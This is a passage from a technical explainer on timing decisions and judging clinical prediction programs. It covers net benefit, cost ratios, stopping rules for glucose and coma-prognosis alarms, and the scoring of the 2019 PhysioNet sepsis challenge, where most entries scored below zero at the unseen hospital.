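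With that processing, and a new model for each of 14 cut-off dates, they could identify rapid drainage reliably by July 15 and slow drainage by August 1, whereas a system that needs the full season can't give an answer before October 15. The 1,000 labelled lakes all came from one summer, and the order in which the outcomes became recognisable wasn't the same for machine-labelled lakes from another year. Still, this is a real problem with a natural start date, no rescaling by future values and about two to three months to gain, which is much of what Wu and colleagues had asked for.

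Hossain and Gani also show why a model needs training on incomplete records. They gave part of an existing full-season model only the data available on May 1. It was right 21 percent of the time, worse than guessing among four equally common outcomes. A model trained for that date was 31 percentage points more accurate.

### When the costs change after training

A hospital's cost ratio can change. An empty bed is worth less in summer than during a winter epidemic, and a new treatment can make a wrong flag more harmful. If the hospital knows the new ratio, it can recalculate the threshold or give the new costs to Economy. Adapting is harder when the costs become known only after the decision. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* gives the example of carbon-fibre parts on a production line. The factory can recover some material from a defective part by rejecting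 it early, but the loss from rejecting it late depends on the type of defect, which nobody knows at the time.

The study kept the classifier fixed and let only the trigger learn from each new cost. It used 20,000 artificial series of 40 points, each with the outline of one of ten digits hidden at a random position. A quarter of the series were used for training and half to simulate the period of use. In one test, the weight on errors dropped suddenly from 0.8 to 0.4, so an error went from being as costly as waiting through four full series to being as costly as waiting through two thirds of one. In another, the weight fell gradually from 1 to 0.1 and rose again. In two further tests, the cost of each case in some classes was drawn at random and was occasionally very large.

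The researchers measured regret, defined as the cost above that of the best possible decision time for each series. When the weights shifted, the triggers Economy, Deep-Calimera and Alert came closest to a threshold retrained from scratch with the true costs. Economy received the new costs one step late. Deep-Calimera is a version of Calimera built on a single neural network. Alert uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries both waiting and deciding and learns from the resulting costs which is better in each situation. A plain threshold that gave all past costs equal weight adapted poorly because the old costs still influenced it. Giving recent costs more weight largely solved this, although that version was slow to return to its original behaviour after the gradual shift.

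Economy lost its advantage when the costs were random, because the latest costs were little help in predicting the next ones. In that case, Deep-Calimera had the lowest regret, followed by Alert.

The methods also differ in what they must observe after a decision. Deep-Calimera needs the rest of the series, to see what waiting would have cost. Alert needs only the data up to its decision, plus the true class and the cost. For the coma patient, even the true class may be unavailable. If doctors withdraw treatment after a flag, nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up, so the program gets no usable feedback on the decisions that matter most. It could learn from flags that didn't change care, but those are less important to get right.

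Reinforcement learning is also a problem at the bedside because the program has to keep trying actions it currently rates as worse. A common setting is to act at random 5 percent of the time. If the program chose between flagging and waiting each hour, half of those random actions would be flags, and about 70 percent of patients would receive a random flag within 48 hours. A developer could run these trials on old recordings instead, but those contain no information about a cost that has only just changed.

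### When the data change and the costs stay the same

In the companion study, Renault, Cornuéjols and their co-authors fixed the weight on errors at 0.8 and changed the data. They used the same kind of hidden digits, in series of 100 points sorted into two classes. Their new method, DQeND, uses reinforcement learning for the whole task. At each step it can wait or predict one of the two classes, and the resulting cost updates both the decision rule and the features it uses. They compared DQeND with two older methods that also learn everything together, ELECTS and EARLIEST, and with Alert attached to a separate classifier.

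The table gives the total cost over 100 rounds, averaged over five runs. Predicting correctly at the last point of every series would give a total of 20, and guessing at the first point would give about 40 if the classes are equally common.

| Method | Pattern moves later gradually | Noise increases gradually | Pattern jumps from start to end | Classes redefined at random times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
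| DQeND | 16.2 | 36.2 | 18.9 | 33.0 |
| ELECTS | 17.3 | 38.6 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| EARLIEST | 20.5 | 43.0 | 19.9 | 32.4 |
| Alert, only the classifier relearns | 29.0 | 46.1 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| Alert, both parts relearn | 31.9 | 37.9 | 23.3 | 30.9 |

Learning everything together helped most when the informative pattern moved within the series. A separate trigger that had learned to decide early kept doing so after the early part of the series had become useless. When noise increased, two of the methods cost more than guessing immediately, and the gap between DQeND and the fully updated version of Alert was small. When the classes changed their meaning, DQeND came last, though the runs varied too much to separate it from most of the others. It also predicted earlier and earlier in that test, which is the most costly way for a trigger to go wrong when the cost ratio is high.

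The researchers then froze parts of DQeND to see which mattered. Freezing the decision part raised the total cost by 18 to 44 percent. Freezing the features raised it by 11 to 32 percent in the gradual tests and made almost no difference in the abrupt ones. A developer who can update only one part should therefore update the decision part.

These results come from artificial data, which let the researchers control each change exactly but leave out most of the difficulties of working in a hospital. The simulated period of use supplied 50,000 labelled series for relearning, while the coma study had only 725 patients. By the time a single hospital had collected enough new cases to retrain this way, its costs and patients might have changed again. Neither study changed the costs and the data together, as a new treatment would.

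### Fixing the error rates and recovering the prices

Some hospitals may be unwilling to put a price on an error. The method from Qiu and colleagues lets them set a minimum sensitivity and a maximum average monitoring cost instead, then looks for the rule with the highest specificity that meets both. The calculation still uses prices, but the program finds them.

It does so with two multipliers, *b* for sensitivity and *a* for monitoring. Let *p*₁ be the share of cases in which the bad event happens, *p*₀ the share in which it doesn't, and μ*ₜ* the risk of the event given the data up to time *t*. The value of issuing a warning is

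η*ₜ* = μ*ₜ*(*b*/*p*₁) − (1 − μ*ₜ*)(1/*p*₀).

This is the same gain-and-loss rule used for the earlier thresholds. A correct warning gains *b*/*p*₁ and a false one loses 1/*p*₀, so a warning is worth giving when the risk is above *p*₁/(*p*₁ + *bp*₀).

The timing comes from a recursion. Let *Cₜ* be the monitoring cost up to time *t*, and let η*ₜ*⁺ be η*ₜ* or zero, whichever is larger. At the last reading, the value is

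*S_T* = η*_T*⁺ − *aC_T*,

and at every earlier one it is

*Sₜ* = max(η*ₜ*⁺ − *aCₜ*, ν*ₜ*),

where ν*ₜ*, the continuation value, is the expected value of *Sₜ*₊₁ given the data so far. The program stops when η*ₜ*⁺ − *aCₜ* is greater than ν*ₜ*. It issues a warning if η*ₜ* is positive, and otherwise ends the monitoring without one. Because every reading has a cost, this rule has the lower boundary that the coma program lacks.

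Suppose half of all cases end in the event and *b* is 2. A correct warning gains 4 and a false one loses 2, so at a risk of 50 percent a warning is worth 1. Suppose also that the next reading will move the risk to either 80 or 20 percent, with equal chance. A warning will be worth 2.8 if the risk rises to 80 percent and won't be worth issuing if it falls to 20. Waiting is therefore worth 1.4 on average, before the cost of the reading, so the program should wait if the reading costs less than 0.4.

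#### How the program finds the multipliers

Qiu and colleagues train one small recurrent network to estimate the risk and another to estimate the continuation value. The second network learns by matching its output at each step to the value calculated for the following step. The program then checks its rule against the targets. If the average monitoring cost is too high, it raises *a*. If sensitivity is too low, it raises *b*. After each adjustment, it updates the second network slightly and checks again, until both measures are close to their targets.

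They prove that, under continuity conditions, some pair of multipliers meets both targets exactly, and that no other rule that meets those targets has fewer false alarms. The proof assumes the true risk and continuation value are known, but a trained network only approximates them. In simulations with five readings per case, where they could calculate the best possible rule, the trained rule almost matched it in two settings. In a third, where the link between the readings and the outcome was more complicated, it fell noticeably short. Supplying the true risk closed the gap, so the shortfall came from the risk estimate, not the timing.

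Their method also had an advantage in the third setting over FIRMBOUND, which uses similar reasoning but summarises the past by the current risk alone. A program that uses only the current risk will treat two patients with the same risk alike, even when one is much more likely to have a clear answer tomorrow.

#### Warnings of low blood glucose

The glucose data came from 201 people aged 60 or over with long-standing type 1 diabetes. Each case was one hour of readings taken every five minutes, and the event to predict was a glucose level of 60 mg/dL or less, lasting at least 20 minutes and starting within the next half hour. At the target sensitivity of 95 percent, the rule reached a specificity of about 80 percent after 42 minutes on average. A rule with a fixed decision time needed nearly the whole hour to do as well. When Qiu and colleagues allowed more monitoring than this, the program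 didn't use all of it.

The 18 minutes are an average over all cases, including those that ended without a warning, so they don't measure how much notice a person with falling glucose would get. In one example the program gave its warning after 50 minutes, when the level had just dropped steeply. The researchers kept windows from the same episode together when they split the data into training and test sets, but they don't report doing the same for windows from the same person, so performance on new patients could be lower.

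A clinic can use the multipliers to calculate how much monitoring time an error counts for under its targets. For the rule in that example, *a* was 0.045 and about 70 percent of the cases involved no event, so one false alarm counted as much as 1/(0.7 × 0.045), or about 32 hours of monitoring. If that seems far too high, the clinic should accept a lower specificity and ask for earlier decisions.

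The number of false alarms the rule accepts to catch one more episode also depends on the population, even when the targets stay the same. That number is *bp*₀/*p*₁, which is 2.3*b* when 30 percent of cases end in an episode, as in the resampled data, and 19*b* when 5 percent do. If the readings before an episode look the same in both populations, *b* stays roughly the same, and the rule accepts about eight times as many false alarms in the second. A clinic that keeps sensitivity fixed as episodes become rarer is therefore giving each false alarm less weight relative to a missed episode. To keep that weight the same, it has to accept a lower sensitivity.

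## Negative net benefit and the decision not to use a predictor

A program can use the best rule that anyone could learn from its data and still leave a hospital worse off than having no program. Net benefit measures this by comparing the program's flags, across a whole population, with the default of never flagging anyone. A negative net benefit means that the losses from wrong flags exceed the gains from correct ones, given the values the hospital has assigned to them.

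### Correct flags minus a price for the wrong ones

The standard formula comes from decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. Close to 2,000 papers a year now mention the method in their abstracts, according to Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*. For *n* patients and a threshold probability *q*,

net benefit = (correct flags)/*n* − (wrong flags)/*n* × *q*/(1 − *q*).

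A correct flag adds 1, and a wrong flag subtracts *q*/(1 − *q*), the odds at the threshold *q*. These odds equal the loss from a wrong flag divided by the gain from a correct one. At a threshold of 10 percent, nine wrong flags cancel one correct flag.

Suppose an alarm monitors 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will have the bad outcome. It flags 170 patients, 80 correctly and 90 wrongly.

| Threshold probability | Price of a wrong flag, in correct flags | Net benefit |
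|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 0.47 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | −0.01 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −0.73 |

At a threshold of 0.10, the alarm has the same net benefit as one that finds 70 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. At 0.50, its net benefit is negative, and the hospital should switch it off. The alarm flags the same patients in every row, with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, so those two figures aren't enough to determine whether it is worth using. Net benefit changes sign at a threshold of 80/170, or 0.47, which is the alarm's positive predictive value.

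Net benefit has no lower limit, but it can't exceed the proportion of patients who are cases. That proportion is a tenth here, so even a perfect predictor could score only 0.10. At a threshold of 0.984, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 3,000 hours with 48 hours left, one wrong flag cancels the benefit of about 61 correct ones, and the alarm would score −5.5.

For the coma patient, a correct flag is worth the number of hours left, so a net benefit of 0.01 is worth four times as much with 48 hours left as with 12. The net benefit formula sets the value of a correct flag to 1 at every threshold, so Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, warn against adding or comparing net benefits across thresholds. Evaluating a program that can flag at any hour therefore requires a total in hours, which Shekhar and colleagues calculate.

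### Beating two simple policies

Without any program, a hospital could flag no one, which scores zero, or flag everyone. In the example, flagging everyone finds all 100 cases but produces 900 wrong flags. That beats the alarm at thresholds below 0.024, where wrong flags carry almost no weight. This limit is the share of cases among the patients the alarm leaves unflagged (20 in 830). The alarm is therefore the best of the three policies at thresholds between 0.024 and 0.47.

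Which policy is harder to beat depends on current practice. Doctors often take a biopsy from every man with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Vickers and colleagues describe a comparison of two models meant to spare some of these men a biopsy. One model ranked patients better but was somewhat miscalibrated. Neither had a higher net benefit than a biopsy for every man unless the risk threshold for biopsy was above 30 percent, and few men would want to wait until their risk was that high before having one.

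A model can also have a large net benefit while improving little on treating everyone. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, tested the ADNEX model on 894 women with an ovarian tumour, 434 of whom had cancer. At a threshold of 10 percent, its net benefit was 0.44. Giving every woman advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of about 0.43, because nearly half of them had cancer and the threshold gives little weight to needless surgery. The model added roughly 0.01, which is equivalent to about nine fewer needless operations per 100 women.

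*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) reviews 32 performance measures. It recommends that researchers always report a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, along with ranking ability, a calibration plot and the distribution of predicted risks in each outcome group. It advises against relying on accuracy, which can give wrong probabilities a better score than correct ones whenever the threshold isn't 50 percent.

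The guidance also notes that when the default is not to intervene, reasonable thresholds usually lie above the share of patients who have the outcome. A hospital can use this to check its cost ratio. About 69 percent of the patients in the coma data died. With 48 hours left and a cost ratio of 100 hours, the two thresholds were 0.52 and 0.68. Both are below 0.69, so this ratio favours giving up on every patient over treating every patient. A hospital that treats every such patient by default must therefore count an error as worse than the loss of 100 hours. If wrong flags also save time and 60 hours remain, its ratio must be above 60/0.31, or about 194 hours.

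#### The same comparison as a cost curve

Computer scientists often plot losses instead of benefits. Millard and colleagues show that one such plot, the Brier curve, always prefers the same program as net benefit at any given threshold. Its loss is

2 × [(1 − *q*) × (missed cases)/*n* + *q* × (wrong flags)/*n*].

At a threshold of 0.50, the alarm with 20 missed cases and 90 wrong flags has a loss of 0.11, while flagging no one has a loss of 0.10. The alarm is worse by 0.01, as before.

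On a Brier curve, however, zero means perfect prediction, so a harmful program doesn't show up as a negative value. The reader has to compare the program's curve with the line for flagging no one. The total costs in the truck competition came without that comparison.

### Why a calibrated program can't do worse than nothing

Take a group of patients to whom a calibrated program gives a risk *r*. Flagging one of them adds, on average,

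*r* − (1 − *r*) × *q*/(1 − *q*) = (*r* − *q*)/(1 − *q*)

to the count of correct flags. The program flags only patients whose risk is at least *q*, so no group of flagged patients can bring the total down. If nobody reaches the threshold, the program stays silent and scores zero.

By the same formula, flagging the remaining patients would lower the total, so flagging everyone can't do better either. Rothblum and Yona use the term "clinical harm" for a predictor that does worse than the better of the two simple policies, flagging everyone and flagging no one. A calibrated predictor used at its proper threshold causes no clinical harm on average, though it can have a negative net benefit in a small test by chance.

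A predictor can avoid harm without being useful. A program that gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 10 percent would be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. It would flag everyone at thresholds up to 10 percent and no one at higher thresholds.

The guarantee also requires calibration among the patients the program flags, at the moment it flags them. A program that checks every hour may not meet this requirement even if its risks are right on average at each hour. Suppose that 300 patients have a predicted risk of 85 percent at hour 40, and 85 percent of them do die. The program flagged 200 of them on the first day, and 90 percent of those patients die. It flags the other 100 for the first time at hour 40, when their predicted risk has just risen, and only 75 percent of them die. With a threshold of 0.84, these new flags have a negative net benefit on average. A developer should therefore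 check calibration on each patient's first flag as well as on all the predictions made at a given hour.

An overall figure can also hide harm to some patients. At a threshold of 0.30, the alarm in the example has a net benefit of 0.04. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients are over 80, and the alarm flags 10 of them correctly and 40 wrongly. The 40 wrong flags offset 17 correct ones, so the alarm does this group more harm than good. Switching it off for them would raise the overall figure to 0.05. Rothblum and Yona cite this kind of harm as a reason to require calibration within subgroups.

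### Repairing the program or withdrawing it

A calibrated program used at the right threshold can't have a negative net benefit on average, so if a large enough test gives a negative figure, the hospital can look for a cause. The predicted risks may be wrong, the threshold may not match the values the hospital assigns to errors and time saved, the patients may differ from those in the training data, or the program may cost more to run than its flags are worth.

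A wrong cut-off is the easiest problem to fix. Researchers often choose the cut-off that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Van Calster and colleagues point out that this treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important and in effect sets the threshold at the share of cases in the population. In the example, that share is 10 percent. A hospital whose weighting of false alarms against missed cases calls for a threshold of 50 percent would lose on every patient flagged at a risk between 10 and 50 percent, and it could stop these losses by raising the cut-off.

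A hospital can correct miscalibration if the scores still rank patients usefully. Suppose the alarm's 170 flags come from a graded score, and the 60 patients with the highest scores include 45 of the cases. At a threshold of 0.50, flagging only these 60 gives a net benefit of 0.045 − 0.015 = 0.03, compared with −0.01 for all 170. Recalibration would lead to the same 60 flags. If the alarm gave only a yes or a no, the hospital could not pick out a smaller group and would have to switch the alarm off.

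Millard and colleagues suggest plotting the best net benefit that any cut-off on the score would give at each threshold. The gap between this curve and the program's actual curve is the possible gain from recalibration. In their simulation of 10,000 cases, the gap was large at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.6. The best cut-off in one set of patients will look better there than elsewhere, so a developer should confirm the gain on new patients.

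Accuracy is a poor guide to whether correcting a predictor has worked. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, the predicted risks came closer to the observed rates, but accuracy at the 10 percent threshold fell. Recalibration can produce more flags if the model had underestimated the risks, and at that threshold several extra wrong flags are acceptable if they come with one more cancer found.

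A change in the population can make a useful alarm harmful even if the software has no fault. If the same alarm keeps its sensitivity and specificity on a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 are cases, it flags 8 patients correctly and 99 wrongly, and its net benefit at a threshold of 0.10 falls from 0.07 to −0.003. Recalibrating a graded score on local patients may solve this. If a new treatment or different equipment has changed which patients are at risk, the scores will also rank patients in the wrong order, and the developer has to retrain the program.

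The last cause is that the program can cost more than its predictions are worth. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to one correct flag and no errors for every 14 patients monitored. If a correct flag is worth $8,000, the program loses money when it costs more than $560 per patient. The hospital could look for a cheaper version, or monitor only patients whose risk is close to the threshold, because only their care is likely to change.

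The hospital should withdraw the program if no cut-off gives a positive net benefit on new patients, or if the running cost exceeds the highest net benefit it can reach. In the first case, a recalibrated version would never raise a flag, so keeping it would only add expense. The hospital should also consider the whole range of weights that reasonable people might give to each kind of error. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) recommends using a model when it has the highest net benefit across such a range. Even then, net benefit covers only the predictions, and a program that predicts well can still harm patients through the treatment decisions it leads to (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025).

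### Benefitter's totals at four cost ratios

Shekhar and colleagues trained Benefitter separately for four cost ratios and tested each version on the same 218 coma patients. The results below come from their preprint and may differ from those in the 2023 journal version.

| Cost ratio | Total benefit | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Share of recording used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 2,737 | 80% | 68% | 83% | 64% |
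| 200 hours | 1,032 | 80% | 67% | 82% | 68% |
| 300 hours | 156 | 82% | 67% | 84% | 68% |
| 400 hours | −1,326 | 82% | 69% | 84% | 70% |

Accuracy was slightly higher at 400 hours than at 100, although the total benefit had turned negative. At 100 hours, E2EL was only four points less accurate than Benefitter, but its total benefit was −2,600.

The program could have scored zero by never flagging anyone, so its negative total at 400 hours needs an explanation. The researchers had trained it for that ratio, the test patients came from the same hospital as the training patients, and the total included no running cost. The remaining explanations are that the estimates of benefit were too high, at least when they first rose above zero, or that the test result was bad luck.

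#### What the ratios mean in dollars

Shekhar and colleagues suggest $4,000 for a unit of intensive-care time and $500,000 for the expected cost of a lawsuit. They say they based their ratio of 100 hours on the average daily cost of intensive care. But if $4,000 is the cost of a day, a lawsuit costs as much as 125 days of intensive care, or 3,000 hours.

The same error affects their conclusion that the program would still be worthwhile with lawsuit costs of up to $1.2 million (300 times $4,000). At $167 an hour, the limit is only about $50,000. By the researchers' own prices, the lawsuit costs ten times that limit.

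#### Flagging everyone in the first hour

The researchers compared Benefitter with other programs, but not with flagging every patient at the start. If 31 percent of the test patients woke up, as in the full data, that policy would wrongly flag 68 patients. At a ratio of 100 hours, those errors would subtract 6,800 units from its net benefit. Because the researchers count time saved even when a flag is wrong, the policy would be credited with the full length of all 218 recordings. It would beat Benefitter's 2,737 units if the recordings averaged more than (2,737 + 6,800)/218, or about 44 hours.

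The recordings lasted between 24 and 96 hours, so an average above 44 is likely. At an average of 60 hours, flagging everyone would score about 6,300 units, more than twice Benefitter's score. No hospital would flag everyone, so the comparison is evidence against the ratio of 100 hours. At a ratio of 200 hours, the recordings would have to average more than 67 hours for flagging everyone to beat Benefitter, and at 300 hours, more than 94. At 400 hours, flagging no one is better than either flagging everyone or using Benefitter.

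#### Whether precision refers to deaths or survivors

Precision and recall normally describe the outcome that a program flags, which here is death. The published accuracy doesn't fit that reading. If 150 of the 218 patients died and Benefitter flagged 68 percent of them with a precision of 80 percent, it would have missed 48 deaths and made about 26 wrong flags. It would then have been right for only 66 percent of patients. The figures fit much better if they describe predictions of survival:

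| Program | Published accuracy | Accuracy implied if deaths are the positive class | Accuracy implied if survivors are the positive class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefitter | 83% | 66% | 85% |
| E2EL | 79% | 58% | 81% |
| M-EDSC | 78% | 56% | 80% |

The remaining two-point difference would disappear if the test group contained about 75 survivors instead of 68. The published precision, 80 percent for Benefitter and 69 percent for M-EDSC, would then be the share of survival predictions that were correct, not the share of flags, as the earlier comparison assumed. With 75 survivors, about 84 percent of Benefitter's flags were correct, compared with 83 percent for E2EL and 82 percent for M-EDSC. On this reading, the three programs' flags were much closer in reliability than the published precision suggests.

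On either reading, Benefitter flagged about a third of the patients who would have woken up, a specificity of 60 to 70 percent. This is far below the 98 percent that Moseby‐Knappe and colleagues set for a single blood marker.

#### A total that falls too slowly

Both readings also imply between 22 and 26 wrong flags at every ratio. Each 100-hour increase in the penalty for a wrong flag should therefore lower the total by roughly 2,400 units, and by more if the program waits longer and saves less time. The published totals fall by only 1,705, then 876, then 1,482.

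The figures for a penalty of 400 hours per wrong flag can't all be right. The penalty for 23 wrong flags would be 9,200 hours, so a total of −1,326 would require savings of about 7,900 hours. But the program left only 30 percent of the recording unused on average, which would save at most 6,300 hours even if every recording had lasted the maximum of 96 hours.

If the counts of errors are right and the totals are wrong, the program breaks even at a lower ratio than the researchers report. With recordings averaging 60 hours and about 24 wrong flags, the savings would cover the errors only up to a ratio somewhere between 170 and 200 hours per error, which is at most about $33,000 at $167 an hour.

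### How certain a positive figure has to be

At a ratio of 300 hours, one more wrong flag would have changed Benefitter's total from 156 to −144. Benefitter raised about 24 wrong flags among 218 patients, and that number would vary by chance by four or five from one group of patients to the next, changing the total by about 1,400 units. The totals at 300 and 400 hours are therefore compatible with a small gain or a small loss. At 100 hours, the same variation changes the total by fewer than 500 units, so the total of 2,737 is clearly above zero. Benefitter's lead over M-EDSC at that ratio was 240 units, less than three wrong flags would subtract.

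Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. Vickers and colleagues described one method in the 2008 paper *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*. The researcher draws patients at random from the data, with replacement, recalculates the net benefit, and repeats this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. To compare a model with flagging everyone, the researcher should calculate the difference within each sample, because a sample with few cases lowers the net benefit of both.

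#### The case for acting on the best estimate

By 2023, Vickers and colleagues had come to think that such intervals usually do harm when people use them to decide whether to adopt a model. They compare the decision to choosing between two buses to a station. If the available data give one route a 70 percent chance of arriving on time and the other 67 percent, a traveller should take the first even if the difference isn't statistically significant, because the traveller has to take one of them and has no reason to prefer the second.

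One medical example is a well-calibrated model for deciding which men need a prostate biopsy, tested on 600 patients. At a threshold of 10 percent, the model has a net benefit of 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying everyone, which means nine fewer biopsies per 100 men with no loss of benefit. The difference narrowly misses statistical significance. A study would need four or five times as many patients to have a reasonable chance of confirming it. At a threshold of 7.5 percent it would need about 12,000 patients, and at 5 percent even 250,000 would probably not be enough. Doctors who insisted on significance would keep doing needless biopsies while waiting for studies that are too expensive to run.

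Vickers and colleagues argue that decision-makers should act on the best current estimate and use the uncertainty around it to decide whether to do more research. They would use a model with the highest estimated net benefit even if the interval included a clear possibility of harm, but in that case they would also call for more data.

#### The case for asking for more

Kerr, Marsh and Janes argued in a 2019 editorial that policy makers need some measure of uncertainty, especially when the current policy is to treat no one. Using a model to start an intervention exposes people to a new burden, whereas using one to avoid routine biopsies removes an existing burden. Vickers and colleagues reply that they have found no worked example, in this editorial or elsewhere in the literature, in which an uncertainty interval improves the decision. Kerr and Vickers both co-wrote the 2024 guidance, which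 recommends confidence intervals for performance measures where possible but makes an exception for clinical utility, describing the question as a topic of recent debate.

The bus argument is sound if the sum includes every harm and the traveller must leave now. In the coma example, neither condition clearly holds. A hospital can run the program without showing its flags to anyone, see which patients wake up, and decide later. If doctors withdraw treatment after a flag, nobody can find out whether the flag was wrong, so the hospital would learn more from this silent test than from using the program. Deciding when to adopt the program is therefore also a stopping problem, in which waiting has a continuation value.

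Value-of-information analysis, which Vickers and colleagues recommend, can estimate how much further evidence is worth. At a ratio of 300 hours, the estimated net benefit is 156 units with a typical error of about 1,400, so the chance of a true benefit is only about 54 percent. If the hospital knew the true figure, it could use the program only when that figure was positive. For a normally distributed error, this would gain an average of about 640 units per 218 patients, compared with 156 for using the program straight away. Perfect knowledge would thus be worth about 480 units, three times the expected gain from immediate use. A silent test would not provide perfect knowledge, but with odds this close to even, it is likely to be worth the delay.

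A larger test reduces the sampling error but not the uncertainty about how many saved hours an error cancels out. Benefitter wrongly flagged more than 20 of the 218 patients. If each error cancels out 3,000 hours, as the researchers' dollar figures imply, more than two wrong flags would have made the net benefit negative, even if every recording had lasted 96 hours.

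## Sepsis alarms scored by the time at which they sound

In sepsis, missing a case is usually a worse error than raising a false alarm. The reverse is true for the coma patient, for whom a wrong flag is the worse error and a missed death only wastes time. A sepsis alarm leads to blood tests, closer observation and perhaps antibiotics, all of which doctors can stop if the alarm was false, but a patient whose sepsis is missed can die. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* puts the increase in mortality at 4 percent for each hour that treatment is delayed.

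In 2019 PhysioNet, which publishes physiological data for research, and the conference Computing in Cardiology held a competition in which the score depended on when each alarm sounded. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. The organisers collected hourly records of more than 60,000 intensive care patients from three American hospital systems, A, B and C. For every hour of every record, a program had to predict, yes or no, whether sepsis was coming, using only the data up to that hour.

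### What an alarm earns at each hour

The score counts hours from the onset of sepsis. Onset is when doctors first suspect an infection, judged by their orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, or when a standard measure of organ failure rises by two points, whichever comes first. A patient counts as a sepsis case only if the two events occur close together.

An alarm scores highest, at one point, six hours before sepsis onset. The score falls linearly on either side, reaching zero 12 hours before onset and three hours after it. A missing alarm is not penalized until six hours before onset. The penalty then grows linearly to two points at three hours after onset, when scoring stops. A false alarm, or one more than 12 hours before onset, loses 0.05 points an hour.

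| Time | Alarm on | Alarm off | Gain from having it on | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours before onset | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 9% |
| 6 hours before | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 5% |
| Onset | 0.33 | −1.33 | 1.67 | 3% |
| 3 hours after | 0 | −2.00 | 2.00 | 2% |
| Any hour, patient never gets sepsis | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | – |

The last column applies the earlier gain-and-loss rule to a patient who is either at that point relative to onset or will never develop sepsis. Six hours before onset, an alarm gains 1 if it is right and loses 0.05 if it is wrong, so it is worth sounding at any risk above 0.05/1.05, or about 5 percent. This threshold falls over time because each hour makes a missed case more harmful, whereas the coma patient's threshold rose because a late flag saved little.

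The organisers add up the points over all hours and patients and then rescale the total:

score = (total − total for silence)/(best possible total − total for silence).

A perfect program scores 1, and one that never sounds an alarm scores 0.

### One patient with sepsis and one without

Suppose a patient's sepsis begins at hour 48, and that once the program sounds its alarm, the alarm stays on.

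| Alarm starts | Points | Rescaled for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 30 | 7.2 | 0.98 |
| Hour 36 | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| Hour 42 | 5.0 | 0.86 |
| Hour 45 | 1.7 | 0.67 |
| Hour 48 | −2.7 | 0.42 |
| Never | −10.0 | 0 |

An alarm that starts at hour 45, for example, loses 0.7 points for not sounding from hours 42 to 44 and earns 2.3 from then on. An alarm that starts six hours too early loses only 0.3 points, while one that starts at onset scores more than ten points below the best.

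A second patient stays for 60 hours and never develops sepsis. For this patient, a program scores zero if it never sounds an alarm, −0.5 if it sounds a false alarm for ten hours, and −3 if its alarm is on throughout. If the program starts its alarm at hour 45 for the first patient and sounds a false alarm for ten hours for the second, its total is 1.2 points. A program that never sounded an alarm would have scored −10 in total, and a perfect program would have scored 7.5, so the rescaled score is (1.2 + 10)/(7.5 + 10), or 0.64.

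For a patient with sepsis, a perfectly timed alarm scores 17.5 points more than no alarm, which is enough to offset 350 hours of false alarms. The score therefore tolerates false alarms very well, but an alarm that was always on would still score worse than one that never sounded. According to the 2019 manuscript by Reyna and colleagues, 8.8 percent of the patients in hospital A's public data had sepsis, and the average record was 36 hours long. That makes about 377 hours without sepsis for each sepsis patient, slightly more than a perfectly timed alarm could offset. In hospital B, where sepsis was rarer, there were about 565 such hours for each sepsis patient.

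Missed cases alone can't bring a program's score below zero, because a program that never sounds an alarm misses every case and scores exactly zero. A negative score always means that the program lost more points through alarms on patients without sepsis, or alarms that came far too early, than it gained from useful alarms.

### Below zero at the hospital no team had trained on

The teams received training data from hospitals A and B only. The organisers then tested each team's chosen program on hidden patients from all three hospitals. Reyna and Clifford (2020), in *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes*, list the scores of all 88 programs that ran successfully. These are the leaders, with two lower-ranked entries for comparison:

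| Entry | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I get your signature? (winner) | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 | 0.360 |
| Sepsyd (second) | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 | 0.345 |
| Separatrix (third) | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 | 0.339 |
| FlyingBubble (fourth) | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 | 0.337 |
| CTL-Team (fifth) | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 | 0.337 |
| SailOcean (unofficial) | 0.430 | 0.422 | −0.048 | 0.364 |
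| RadAsadi | 0.382 | 0.335 | 0.048 | 0.323 |
| PhysioNet Example | 0.220 | 0.099 | 0.044 | 0.159 |

About 74 of the 88 programs, including all the leaders, scored below zero at hospital C. By the competition's scoring, hospital C would have been better off with no program than with the winner. This doesn't show in the overall score because hospital C made up only about an eighth of it, judging from how the separate scores combine.

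Suppose the winning program had captured half of the available gain at hospital C, enough to offset 175 hours of false alarms per sepsis patient. To score −0.123, it would have had to produce about 218 hours of them. If a hospital considered an hour of false alarms only half as harmful as the organisers did, the same alarms would score about +0.19. Reyna and colleagues invite hospitals to put in their own values, and hospital C would have to do so before rejecting the program for good.

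#### Why the scores fell

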